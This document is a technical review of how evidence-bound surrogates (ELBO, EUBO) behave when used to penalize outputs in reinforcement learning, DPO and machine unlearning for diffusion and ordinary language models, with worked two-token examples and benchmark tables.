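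The best variant is an equal mixture of the EUBO and the ELBO, but the average of an upper and a lower bound is neither. In the coin example, the mixture would have fallen from −0.916 to −2.64 while the probability of the output stayed at 0.4. Wang and colleagues justify mixing by proving that some mixture has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone, although their main experiments fix the weights at one half instead of computing the best ones. On Sudoku, the reward under the ELBO penalty rose quickly and then leveled off. Under the EUBO it rose more slowly and less steadily but went higher, and under the mixture it rose fast and also ended high. They attribute the ELBO's early plateau to pushing down a lower bound. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the likelihood of the wrong answers.

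### What the upper bound guarantees

A model that writes only two tokens, each of them A or B, is small enough to compute everything exactly. Let the model fill the two positions in random order. If it starts with the first position, it writes AA with probability b × c, where b is the chance of an A in the first position when both are blank, and c is the chance of an A in the second once the first is A. If it starts with the second position, the probability is d × a, where d is the chance of an A in the second position when both are blank, and a is the chance of an A in the first once the second is A. So

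p(AA) = ½ b c + ½ a d

ELBO = ½ log(b c) + ½ log(a d)

The order has the same role as the coin. Suppose all four probabilities start at 0.5, and training to suppress AA raises a and d to 0.7 and lowers b and c to 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| p(AA) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| log p(AA) | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| ELBO | −1.386 | −2.659 |
| EUBO without C, β = 1 | −1.386 | −1.833 |
| EUBO without C, β = 1.5 | −1.386 | −1.567 |
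| EUBO without C, β = 2 | −1.386 | −1.386 |

The probability of AA has not changed, but the ELBO has fallen a long way. When β is 1 or 1.5, the quantity that SPG trains on has also fallen a long way, and it is now below the log-likelihood it was supposed to bound from above. Without C, this quantity is an upper bound only if β is at least the number of tokens. AA has two tokens, so it needs β = 2, and the value in the last row correctly stays the same. The experiments used answers of 256 tokens during training, with β between 1 and 2.

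Adding C back restores the bound but makes it useless. If the masking steps are evenly spaced, C equals n² log(T) / β for n tokens and T steps. With 256 tokens, 128 steps and β = 1.5, C is about 212,000. A log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so an upper bound in the hundreds of thousands is uninformative. SPG's formula takes the number of steps to infinity, which makes C infinite too. Lowering the trained part lowers the full bound by the same amount, but the bound remains uninformative.

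The EUBO does change which chances training pushes down hardest. Suppose the two chances of an A in the first position are 0.8 and 0.01. The gradient of the ELBO is 80 times as large for the 0.01, which is already too small to matter much. The gradient of the EUBO is about nine times as large for the 0.8 at β = 1.5, and the same for both at β = 1. This is a good reason to prefer the EUBO for bad answers, and it doesn't depend on C, but the EUBO still doesn't guarantee that training will suppress them.

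Estimation weakens the bound further. SPG draws only two random maskings per answer, so its estimate of the EUBO is too low on average, as in the coin example. Wang and colleagues also tried a version without this bias, using the inequality log u ≤ u − 1. With β = 1, accuracy on Countdown fell from 66.4% to 57.9%. The line u − 1 is the tangent from the earlier section with its point of contact fixed at 1, so the bound is tight for confident predictions and very loose for the rest. If the average inside the logarithm is 0.01, the logarithm is −4.6 and the tangent gives −0.99. A point of contact closer to the actual average would give a tighter bound, but they did not test one.

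Drawing more maskings helped much more on Countdown than changing the bound did. Using four maskings per answer instead of two raised the mixture's Countdown score from 69.9% to 81.8%, although its MATH500 score fell from 38.4% to 37.6%.

The results also depend heavily on β. On Sudoku, the EUBO version scored 86.1% with β = 1, 37.7% with β = 1.5 and 29.3% with β = 2. The last two are far worse than using no penalty, even though a larger β brings the formula closer to a true upper bound. On Countdown, the EUBO beat the ELBO only with β = 2. With β = 1 and β = 1.5 it scored 66.4% and 66.8%, slightly below the ELBO's 67.1%. Wang and colleagues chose β for each task by test accuracy. This gives the EUBO an advantage, because the ELBO has no such setting to tune.

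### How the gap grows during training

The two-token table also shows that the model can lower the ELBO without lowering the likelihood only by making the two filling orders disagree. Before training, both orders give AA a probability of 0.25. Afterwards, one gives 0.49 and the other 0.01. The gap between the likelihood and the ELBO is zero exactly when the orders agree, so it measures how far the model is from being a coherent diffusion model. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes making the orders disagree as a way of cheating on negative advantages, because damaging the model lowers the ELBO just as making the bad answer rarer does.

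They argue that the damage builds up in two stages. First the ELBO separates from the log-likelihood. Then the updates themselves go wrong, because

gradient of ELBO = gradient of log p − gradient of gap

and part of each step goes into widening the gap instead of changing the likelihood. A wider gap can have a steeper gradient, so the problem can feed on itself.

The first steps are safe, whatever the sign of the advantage, if training starts from a tight bound, where the ELBO and the log-likelihood have the same gradient. The gap is never negative, so where it is zero it is at its minimum, and a smooth function has no slope there. Jiang and colleagues extend this to gaps that are small but not zero. If the slope of the gap changes at a rate of at most L, then

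size of gradient of gap ≤ √(2L × gap)

When the gap between the likelihood and its lower bound is small, the error in each update is small too. If the gap sloped steeply there, a short step downhill would take it below zero, which is impossible. But pretraining does not eliminate the gap. At the rate Ivanov and colleagues measured, it would be 37 for a 256-token answer.

Jiang and colleagues used the two-token model to measure the gap directly. The model's probabilities all started equal, which makes the bound tight. The rewards were 0.8 for AA, 1 for AB, 0.7 for BA and 1 for BB. Training ran for 1,500 steps with exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. Under FPO, a method that uses the ELBO for both good and bad answers, the gap grew substantially. Under SPG with β = 1.5, it grew less but was still considerable. This supports the account of the mechanism, at least in a model with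 six parameters. In a model with billions of parameters, calculating the gap would take too much compute.

Their remedy is to keep tightening the bound during training. In the full version, the current model generates answers and then trains on them by raising their ELBO, whatever their reward. On these answers,

average ELBO = constant − KL(old model ‖ new model) − average gap

so the highest possible value leaves the distribution of answers unchanged and closes the gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning steps follow, and then the cycle repeats. This is the same tighten-then-step procedure that the earlier section described for GANs and energy-based models, except that here the model changes to fit q, because the random masking that serves as q is fixed.

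Running the tightening to completion each time would be slow, so the practical version adds a small multiple of the ELBO's gradient to every update, for good and bad answers alike. Averaged over the model's own samples, the gradient of log p is zero because probabilities must sum to one, so on average the added term only pushes toward a smaller gap. For FPO, ignoring its limits on step size, this is the same as adding a constant to every advantage, which is a much milder form of the reward shift that failed in the SPG experiments. With a weight of 0.05, an answer with an advantage of −0.33 would still get −0.28, so training would continue to lower its ELBO.

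In the language experiments, the prompts for LLaDA-8B-Instruct contained no worked examples. The SPG paper put three solved puzzles before each Sudoku, so its Sudoku results are not comparable with these. All answers were 256 tokens long.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
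| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

Without the regularizer, FPO scored below the untrained model on Countdown (16.8%) and level with it on Sudoku (6.7%). The regularizer made a large difference on both tasks but little difference on mathematics.

These gains are uncertain for several reasons. At lengths of 128 and 512 tokens, SPG did better on Countdown without the regularizer (68.8% and 70.3%) than with it (44.5% and 55.5%), and the same was true on Sudoku. Countdown results also varied widely with the regularizer's weight, with 55.5% at a weight of 0.03, 80.1% at 0.05 and 52.7% at 0.07. Jiang and colleagues report that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and that Sudoku runs tend to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a jump between these levels may be due as much to luck as to the method. The SPG baseline is also weak, since Wang and colleagues had reached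 70.7% on Countdown at the same length.

### The sampler does not follow the ELBO's model

Even a perfectly tight ELBO might describe the wrong distribution, because it gives the likelihood of an answer under a model that fills positions in random order. But diffusion language models usually predict all the masked tokens at once, keep the most confident predictions, mask the rest again and repeat. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDSD* that the choice of which tokens to keep changes how likely each answer is, and that the ELBO leaves this choice out.

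The choice of sampler can greatly change how often a model writes the penalized answer. In the two-token model after training, with a and d at 0.7 and b and c at 0.1, random filling writes AA 25% of the time. A sampler that keeps the more confident token usually begins with a B in the first position, and it writes AA only 4.9% of the time. With other values, the confident sampler writes AA more often than random filling does. When a and d are 0.9, b is 0.5 and c is 0.02, the ELBO corresponds to a probability of 0.09, but random filling writes AA 41% of the time and the confident sampler writes it 81% of the time. From a starting point of 25%, the probability given by the ELBO has fallen by a factor of almost three, while AA has become about three times as common under the confident sampler. An upper bound on the random-order likelihood would not prevent this either.

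Many methods also reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model and correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Tang and colleagues argue that a ratio computed from ELBOs is biased both by the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood and by the sampler.

Their own method, Guided Denoiser Self-Distillation (GDSD), avoids likelihoods. It takes the old model's log-probability for an answer given a partly masked version of it, adds a multiple of the advantage, and trains the new model to match the result by minimizing the squared difference. A bad answer therefore gets a target somewhat below its old score. Once the model reaches that target, training stops pushing the score down, as it did with the substitute images in *Selective Amnesia*. Reaching the target doesn't guarantee how often the confident sampler will produce the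 answer, because the targets are still computed on randomly masked text.

On LLaDA-8B, without worked examples and averaged over three lengths, GDSD solved 89.4% of Sudokus and 83.1% of Countdown problems, compared with 82.4% and 69.9% for SPG. ESPO, which Tang and colleagues class among the methods that rely on an ELBO, also did better than SPG, solving 86.0% and 81.0%, although it doesn't use an upper bound for bad answers. The comparison mixes results from several papers with reruns, and small differences mean little. Tang and colleagues report 88.2% for SPG on Sudoku at 256 tokens, while Jiang and colleagues reported 25.1%.

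### Plain ELBO penalties that work

Work on image generators in 2026 makes the case against the ELBO look even weaker. Earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning with ELBO surrogates did poorly on images, and many instead used the probabilities of individual denoising steps. These are easy to compute, but using them requires a slower random sampler and training on every denoising step used to generate an image. *V-GRPO* (Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy, 2026) returned to the ELBO and attributed the earlier failures to noisy ELBO estimates. The denoising error varies enormously with the amount of noise added to the image, so if each image in a group gets its own random noise levels, the differences between their ELBO estimates mostly reflect which levels were drawn.

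They changed the estimate by giving every image for the same prompt the same noise levels and noise, spreading the levels evenly over the whole range, and reweighting the errors to keep them on a similar scale. They also limited how far each update could move the model, but they did not use an upper bound for the bad images. The average reward on FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, then rose from 1.25 to 1.45 in 300 steps, compared with 1.41 for MixGRPO, a leading method based on denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method matched the reward of DiffusionNFT, another strong competing method, in 580 steps instead of 1,700.

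Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, varied the training objective, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Using the ELBO of the finished image as the likelihood estimate mattered more than the choice of objective. Their best version raised the score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, from 0.24 to 0.95 in under 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as FlowGRPO, a method that uses the denoising steps. Choi and colleagues treat the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood as a constant that training can ignore. If the gap does stay constant, lowering the ELBO lowers the log-likelihood by the same amount, and the direction problem disappears. They do not prove that it stays constant, but their results suggest that it changes too little to do much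 harm.

Several features of reinforcement learning probably help limit the gap. Training starts from a model that has already been trained at length to raise its ELBO, and the update limits keep it close to that starting point. Training also continues to raise the ELBO of good answers. As in unlearning, it helps that a diffusion model has no encoder to train. Perhaps most importantly, the bad answers are newly sampled from the model during training. If a penalty lowers the ELBO of a wrong answer but leaves it just as likely, the model will soon produce it again and training will penalize it again. The falling reward would also show up in the training curve. An unlearning method with a fixed forget set lacks this correction unless someone samples from the model.

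The same features give less protection against rare behavior. An answer that turns up once in a million samples will almost never appear in a group of six, so reinforcement learning would seldom penalize it again. The benchmark accuracies for the language models come from picking the most probable token each time, so they give little evidence about the models' low-probability outputs.

### Preference training on pairs of images

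Preference training usually lacks this correction, because it works from a fixed collection of pairs. Each pair holds a preferred output w and a rejected output l for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward function, by increasing the margin

[ log p(w) − log p_ref(w) ] − [ log p(l) − log p_ref(l) ]

where p_ref is a frozen copy of the original model. The loss falls as the margin grows, and flattens out once the margin is large.

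Image generators cannot compute these likelihoods, so Diffusion-DPO, the version for diffusion models, uses denoising errors as a stand-in for the negative ELBO. The margin becomes

(fall in error on the preferred image) + (rise in error on the rejected image)

with both changes measured from the original model. Apart from the weighting, this is a difference between two lower bounds, which is not a bound on anything. The true margin equals this one plus the change in the gap for the preferred image, minus the change in the gap for the rejected image. If the gap on the rejected image grows enough, the loss can improve while the true margin shrinks.

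The loss can also improve while the model gets worse at both images. Suppose the original model has an error of 1.0 on each. Training could lower the error on the preferred image to 0.9 and leave the other unchanged, for a margin of 0.1. It could instead raise the errors to 1.2 on the preferred image and 2.0 on the rejected one, for a margin of 0.8. The second result has the lower loss, even though the model reconstructs the preferred image less well than before. The two errors have equal weight in the margin, but the error on the preferred image cannot fall below zero, and pretraining has already reduced it. The error on the rejected image can rise without limit, so most of the possible improvement in the loss comes from raising that error, which is the unsound direction.

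Researchers trained the diffusion language model LLaDA-1.5 in the same way, starting from LLaDA-8B-Instruct and using DPO on 350,000 preference pairs, with ELBOs in place of likelihoods. When Wang and colleagues tested it for the SPG paper, it scored 77.6% on GSM8K, averaged over three lengths, compared with 75.5% for the original. Countdown rose from 17.5% to 21.5%, and MATH500 barely moved. So the loss need not damage a model, although these scores don't measure whether the rejected answers became less likely. Exact likelihoods would not remove every problem, since DPO can make preferred answers less likely even in ordinary language models. Tracking the denoising errors on preferred and rejected outputs separately during training would at least show whether the margin is growing because the model has improved on the preferred outputs or become worse on the rejected ones.

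## Unlearning facts in masked diffusion language models

Unlearning a fact from a language model also relies on a fixed list of examples, usually questions with their true answers. Gradient ascent on an ordinary language model lowers the exact log-likelihood of each answer. Masked diffusion language models have no exact log-likelihood, so Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, instead raise the masked-token loss the model was trained on, which is the negative of the ELBO. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, which introduces LLaDA, that this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Raising it may therefore leave the answer as likely as before.

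Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, regard the gap between the lower bound and the likelihood as negligible for a well-trained model, but Ivanov and colleagues measured a gap that was not negligible. In any case, gradient ascent deliberately makes the model predict the forget set badly, so a model that starts out well trained on these answers doesn't stay that way.

### Low answer probability, high word overlap

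Lee and colleagues tested the converted methods on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on all the answers, then tried to remove 20 of the authors. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on those 20 with ordinary training on authors to keep. NPO and SimNPO weaken the ascent as an answer becomes unlikely, and WGA gives the most weight to the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability. The last row shows Lee and colleagues' own method, Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU).

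Overlap here is the ROUGE-L score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order.

| Method | LLaDA: answer probability | LLaDA: overlap | LLaDA: overlap, kept authors | Dream: answer probability | Dream: overlap | Dream: overlap, kept authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.380 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
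| Gradient ascent | 0.020 | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.079 | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| Gradient difference | 0.061 | 0.533 | 0.676 | 0.002 | 0.426 | 0.783 |
| NPO | 0.009 | 0.372 | 0.726 | 0.031 | 0.361 | 0.742 |
| SimNPO | 0.036 | 0.485 | 0.804 | 0.002 | 0.297 | 0.853 |
| WGA | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.696 | 0.051 | 0.370 | 0.821 |
| MDU, temperature 0 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.868 | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.904 |

Applying gradient difference to Dream cut the answer probability by a factor of more than 400, but cut the overlap by only about half. The bound seems to have fallen sharply while the model kept giving the answer, though whether that happened depends on what the two numbers measure.

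For an ordinary language model, answer probability is the exact likelihood, averaged geometrically over the tokens. For a diffusion model, Lee and colleagues draw 128 random maskings, average the loss per hidden token, and take the exponential of its negative. Apart from sampling error, this equals

answer probability = exp( ELBO / number of tokens )

So the metric is the quantity that gradient ascent pushes down, on a different scale. The true probability per token is at least 0.002.

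A few very unlikely tokens can also greatly lower the answer probability. If 95% of the predictions had probability 1 and the other 5% had probability one in a billion, the plain average would be 0.95, but the answer probability would be 0.35. Something like this may happen in LLaDA, which reproduced most of the wording of the true answers before unlearning, although its answer probability was only 0.380.

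### Overlap without a leak

Overlap is also a flawed measure, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the true answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa." The same sentence with an invented name would match five of the seven words and score 0.71. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) warns of the same weakness.

*Cascade* (2026) provides the best available baseline. Ordinary language models trained without the 20 authors still had overlaps of 0.386 and 0.405, with answer probabilities of 0.124 and 0.108. Dream's overlap of 0.426 after gradient difference is therefore about what a model never trained on these authors would score, while LLaDA's 0.533 is clearly higher. The comparison is rough because these papers don't include a diffusion model retrained without the authors, but it means that the contrast between 0.002 and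 0.426 on Dream is weak evidence of a leak.

After unlearning with gradient difference, LLaDA described a book on Islamic faith and spirituality as a work of "Christian theology and spirituality", keeping the old template but inserting a wrong fact. When asked about another author, it still named Santiago, the city where she grew up. After unlearning with SimNPO, LLaDA correctly gave the first book's theme as Islamic.

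Garber and Tirer (2026) give a clearer case in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*. They repeated these methods with their own settings and asked Dream for an author's name and birthplace. The true answer was Rajeev Majumdar, born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. After WGA, Dream produced repeated fragments that included "Bangladesh Dhaka Bangladesh". Yet over the whole forget set, this model's average answer probability was 0.002 and its average overlap was 0.033, both of which indicate almost complete forgetting.

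Another possible explanation, besides a widening gap, is that the exact sentence in the forget set did become very unlikely but the fact survived in other wordings. In that case, even the sentence's exact likelihood would not have revealed that the fact remained. Both papers report only the ELBO-based estimate, so the published numbers aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The exact likelihood can be computed for short facts. If a name or date takes up ten tokens and the rest of the answer is filled in, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible tokens. Running the model once on each would give the exact probability of the name or date, averaged over all 3.6 million orders in which its tokens could be filled in.

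### A fixed target instead of descent

Lee and colleagues observe that gradient ascent and NPO have no endpoint and keep moving the model away from where it started. MDU adds an endpoint, much as *Selective Amnesia* did for images. At each training step, it hides some tokens of the true answer and has the original model predict them with the question hidden as well. It then trains the model being unlearned, which sees the question, to match this prediction, called the anchor, at each hidden position, so that the question no longer helps the model predict the answer.

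A temperature τ between 0 and 1 adjusts the anchor by raising its probabilities to the power τ and rescaling them. The anchor is unchanged at τ = 1 and uniform at τ = 0, where the model should assign equal probability to every token in its vocabulary.

LLaDA answers questions about the removed authors with broken text or nothing when τ is set to 0, and with fluent sentences containing substitute facts when τ is set to 1. In one answer at τ = 1, it gave a birth date as October 26, 1951 instead of June 9, 1951, so the year was still correct.

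Lee and colleagues also report pseudo-perplexity, the exponential of the average masked-token loss. It is essentially one divided by the answer probability. The medians for LLaDA were:

| | Removed authors | Kept authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.63 | 3.16 | 1.27 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 25,452 | 2.92 | 1.27 |
| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 3,347 | 2.22 | 1.19 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 15.80 | 2.49 | 1.18 |

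Uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary of 126,464 tokens would give a pseudo-perplexity of 126,464, while the retrained models in *Cascade* correspond to only about 8 or 9. The value of 25,452 is therefore far higher than ignorance of the facts would produce, and it shows that training moved the model a long way toward its uniform target.

Unlearning raises pseudo-perplexity, but that doesn't guarantee that the answers are gone. Pseudo-perplexity is only an upper bound on perplexity, because the ELBO is a lower bound on log-likelihood. In an extreme case, the two-token model from the discussion of penalties guesses uniformly at the first position when both are blank, and at the second position once the first is A. It still predicts A with certainty at the second position when both are blank, and at the first position once the second is A. Its pseudo-perplexity for AA is 356, yet filling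 the positions in random order produces AA half the time. A sampler that keeps the most confident prediction fills the second position first and produces AA every time.

MDU's training loss would reveal this case because it would still be at half its maximum. If the loss reached zero for every masking at τ = 0, the answer would be equally improbable under every filling order, and no gap could hide it. The loss is therefore better evidence of forgetting than the pseudo-perplexity, although the average loss can still be small when the answer survives under a few maskings.

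### Facts in garbled text

When Garber and Tirer ran the MDU recipe at τ = 0, the models still printed facts that the unlearning was meant to remove. When asked where an author was born, LLaDA printed "Ji-Yeon, the of the000, was born.,190, in Seoul, South Korea." When asked which universities another author had attended, Dream repeated a wrong name many times but also printed "Karachi" and "Cambridge", both correct.

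The garbled answers come from Garber and Tirer's repetition of the experiment, not from the models behind the pseudo-perplexity of 25,452. Lee and colleagues released neither their trained models nor the learning rate for unlearning, so Garber and Tirer had to choose settings. They also changed how the training paired examples to forget with examples to keep. At τ = 1, where both papers give full results, Dream's answer probability for the removed authors was 0.000 in the original and 0.326 in the repetition. The garbled answers show that the recipe can leave facts in a model, but not that facts remained in a model with a pseudo-perplexity of 25,452. Two chosen examples also don't show how often this happens.

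The low overlap in MDU's own run does not rule this out either. The Seoul answer contains about 80% of the words of the true one, and with an average overlap of 0.069, up to 9% of LLaDA's answers could have scored that high. An answer can also reveal the facts with a low score. The answer about universities names both of them but matches only 4 of 25 words ("University" twice and the two names), so it scores 0.16, well below the 0.4 of a model with no knowledge of the facts.

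### The order of the KL divergence

Garber and Tirer identify the anchor as one of two causes of MDU's incomplete forgetting. Its input excludes the question but includes any unmasked answer tokens. If half of a name is unmasked, the anchor may predict the rest, and training then moves the model toward the fact it should forget.

The other cause is the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Let q be the model's prediction for one hidden token and p the anchor's. MDU minimizes KL(q ‖ p), the average of log(q/p) over tokens drawn from q. Garber and Tirer minimize KL(p ‖ q), the average of log(p/q) over tokens drawn from p. Both are zero only when q equals p, but they differ in how hard they push on the way there. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradients for the score of token k are

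gradient of KL(q ‖ p) = q_k × ( log(q_k / p_k) − KL(q ‖ p) )

gradient of KL(p ‖ q) = q_k − p_k

Suppose the model has memorized token y, so that q_y is almost 1. Then KL(q ‖ p) is almost equal to log(q_y / p_y), and the bracket in the first formula is close to zero. Every other token has a q_k close to zero, so its gradient vanishes too. The second formula gives nearly 1 for the memorized token unless the anchor also favors it. With a uniform anchor over LLaDA's vocabulary:

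| Probability of the memorized token | Gradient of KL(q ‖ p) | Gradient of KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.999 |

MDU's order pushes harder until the probability reaches about 0.93, and much more weakly above that. This matters because, after fine-tuning, LLaDA assigned a probability above 0.99 to 77.2% of the answer tokens that Garber and Tirer checked. After nine epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning at τ = 1, 18.8% were still above 0.99 with MDU's order and only 0.9% with the reverse order. The share with MDU's order had stopped falling by about the sixth epoch.

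Minimizing the divergence in the reversed order, KL(p ‖ q), also optimizes in a sound direction. It is equivalent to raising the average log-probability of tokens drawn from the anchor, so the true answer becomes less likely because other tokens become more likely.

Their method, Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (EMDU), reverses the order and hides the whole answer from the anchor. Garber and Tirer tuned the learning rate and training length of every method and used τ = 1 for both MDU and EMDU. The table gives word overlap with the true answers.

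| Method | LLaDA: removed authors | LLaDA: kept authors | Dream: removed authors | Dream: kept authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Gradient difference | 0.407 | 0.510 | 0.717 | 0.838 |
| NPO | 0.231 | 0.622 | 0.039 | 0.797 |
| SimNPO | 0.151 | 0.615 | 0.016 | 0.786 |
| WGA | 0.042 | 0.485 | 0.033 | 0.706 |
| MDU | 0.113 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.394 |
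| EMDU | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.855 |

EMDU forgets the most of the targeted material and keeps the most of the rest, but NPO and SimNPO, which lower an ELBO, come close to it on Dream. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same two methods left overlaps of 0.361 and 0.297 on Dream, so the settings evidently matter a great deal. Lowering the bound didn't prevent these methods from suppressing the original wording.

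The KL order also matters less than expected from the gradients. Reversing the order alone lowered LLaDA's overlap from 0.113 to 0.031, but hiding the answer from the anchor without reversing the order lowered it to 0.032. The weak gradient slows forgetting but does not prevent it. Only the two changes together preserved knowledge of the other authors well.

EMDU's scores are so low mostly because the model returns empty answers. It did so for 71.8% of the forget questions on LLaDA and 99.0% on Dream, but for at most 0.5% of the other questions. Hiding both question and answer from the anchor probably causes this, since these models learn to fill unused space with end-of-text tokens. Garber and Tirer consider an empty answer safer than garbled text or a confident invention, and it does avoid leaking anything. The model's answers stayed empty when they reworded the questions, with overlaps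 of 0.090 on LLaDA and 0.008 on Dream.

Results were weaker on RWKU, a benchmark about real people that has no set of facts to keep. There EMDU left 35% to 60% of the forget questions unanswered, and Dream's score on questions about related people fell from 0.361 to 0.152.

### Output length, number of steps and helpful context

An empty answer to a question also doesn't show what the model would write if the user supplied half of the sentence. Diffusion models can use text on both sides of a blank, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Diffusion Large Language Model Unlearning*, presented at a 2026 conference, found that they tend to reproduce unlearned information when that text is informative. The paper trains a second model to write such text, while training the diffusion model not to reproduce the information in response.

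It also found that forgetting is highly sensitive to generation settings, which Garber and Tirer identify as the length of the output and the number of denoising steps. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the number of steps matters. The model cannot condition tokens filled in during the same step on one another. With more steps, it can condition each token on more of the text already in place, and if that text is correct, it is more likely to complete a memorized passage. In their example, LLaDA recovered an email address from its training data over several steps but not in one.

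The proof assumes that additional correct text never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. An unlearned model may violate this assumption, as in the two-token example, where a correct first token makes the second harder to predict. More steps could then make a leak less likely, so testing only the largest number of steps may not be the strictest test. The answer probability can't identify the strictest number of steps, because it doesn't depend on how many the sampler uses.

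Garber and Tirer tried six combinations of length and steps. MDU's overlap ranged from 0.113 to 0.171 on LLaDA and from 0.210 to 0.270 on Dream, while EMDU's never exceeded 0.037. Changing the settings affected overlap much less than switching between these two methods did.

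## Unlearning one wording of a fact in ordinary language models

Ordinary language models generate text from left to right and have an exact log-likelihood, so gradient ascent on a forget set involves no hidden filling order that could create a gap between a lower bound and the true likelihood.

A forget set usually contains one wording of each fact, and a model can state the same fact in thousands of ways. Making one wording unlikely doesn't guarantee that the model becomes unlikely to state the fact, because the probability of that wording is only a lower bound on the probability that the model states the fact at all.

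### One string and the whole behavior

Let S be the set of all answers to a question that reveal the fact. The probability of the behavior is the sum over the set:

P(S) = Σ p(y), summed over all answers y in S

No term is negative, so p(y) ≤ P(S) for any single answer y.

Several sample answers give a bound of the same kind. If q is the distribution of the samples over S, Jensen's inequality gives

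log P(S) = log E_q[ p(y) / q(y) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(y) ] + H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the samples, which is zero for a single wording and log 10 for ten equally common ones. The right side is an ELBO in which the wording is the hidden variable and the dataset is the helper q. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to p(y)/P(S), the mix of wordings the model uses when it reveals the fact.

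The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so ordinary training on sample answers raises this ELBO. That is a sound way to teach a behavior, but gradient ascent on the loss for the same samples lowers the ELBO, which doesn't guarantee that the behavior becomes less likely.

Suppose a model gives the target wording with probability 0.30, a paraphrase of it with probability 0.25, and a harmless or wrong answer the rest of the time. If training cuts the probability of the target wording to one in a million, the other answers must gain about 0.30 in total, because the probabilities add up to 1.

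| | Before | After, if the 0.30 spreads in proportion | After, if it goes to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target wording | 0.30 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Other answers | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Behavior (target and paraphrases) | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The target has become 300,000 times rarer, but the behavior has fallen by about a third or not at all.

Adding the paraphrase to the forget set doesn't restore the guarantee. If there is only one paraphrase and q weights the two wordings equally, the ELBO before training corresponds to a probability of 0.548, close to the true 0.55. After training, in the proportional case, it corresponds to 0.0012, while the true probability is 0.36. Gradient ascent on both wordings would usually lower both probabilities, but the average of their logarithms can fall without limit even if only one of them falls.

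### Where the freed probability goes

A language model computes a score for every option and converts the scores into probabilities. If the options are whole answers with separate scores, a gradient ascent step of size η on the target's loss has these effects:

target's score falls by η × (1 − probability of the target)

every other score rises by η × that answer's own probability

The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest boost, which makes its next boost larger still. Suppose one paraphrase has the whole 0.25 probability in the example, and 45 wrong answers have 0.01 each. By the time small steps have cut the target's probability to one in a million, the paraphrase's has risen above 0.99. The model now reveals the fact almost every time, up from 55% of the time before training. If a single wrong answer has the full 0.45 instead, it ends up with nearly all the probability, and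 the model reveals the fact less than 1% of the time.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) covers this "squeezing effect" and extends the same kind of analysis to preference training and reinforcement learning. In a real network, different answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one sentence also tends to lower the probability of similar sentences. This works against the squeezing, and we can only tell which effect is stronger by measuring.

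Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that squeezing explains why unlearned models often rephrase what they should have forgotten. They used NPO, a softened form of gradient ascent, to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. When asked which language one author usually writes in, the unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English," although the original answer's probability score had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the model's reply from 1.00 to 0.20. English is also an easy guess, so this reply alone doesn't prove that the model retained the fact. Plain gradient ascent brought the scores on another question to zero, but the model only repeated the word "always".

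Preference training gives clearer evidence that probability can move between wordings. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a single prompt asking whether they agreed with a statement, with preferred and rejected answers each one token long. DPO optimizes only the margin between the two answers, so both can lose probability to other tokens, which the researchers call likelihood displacement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

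| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Probability of preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
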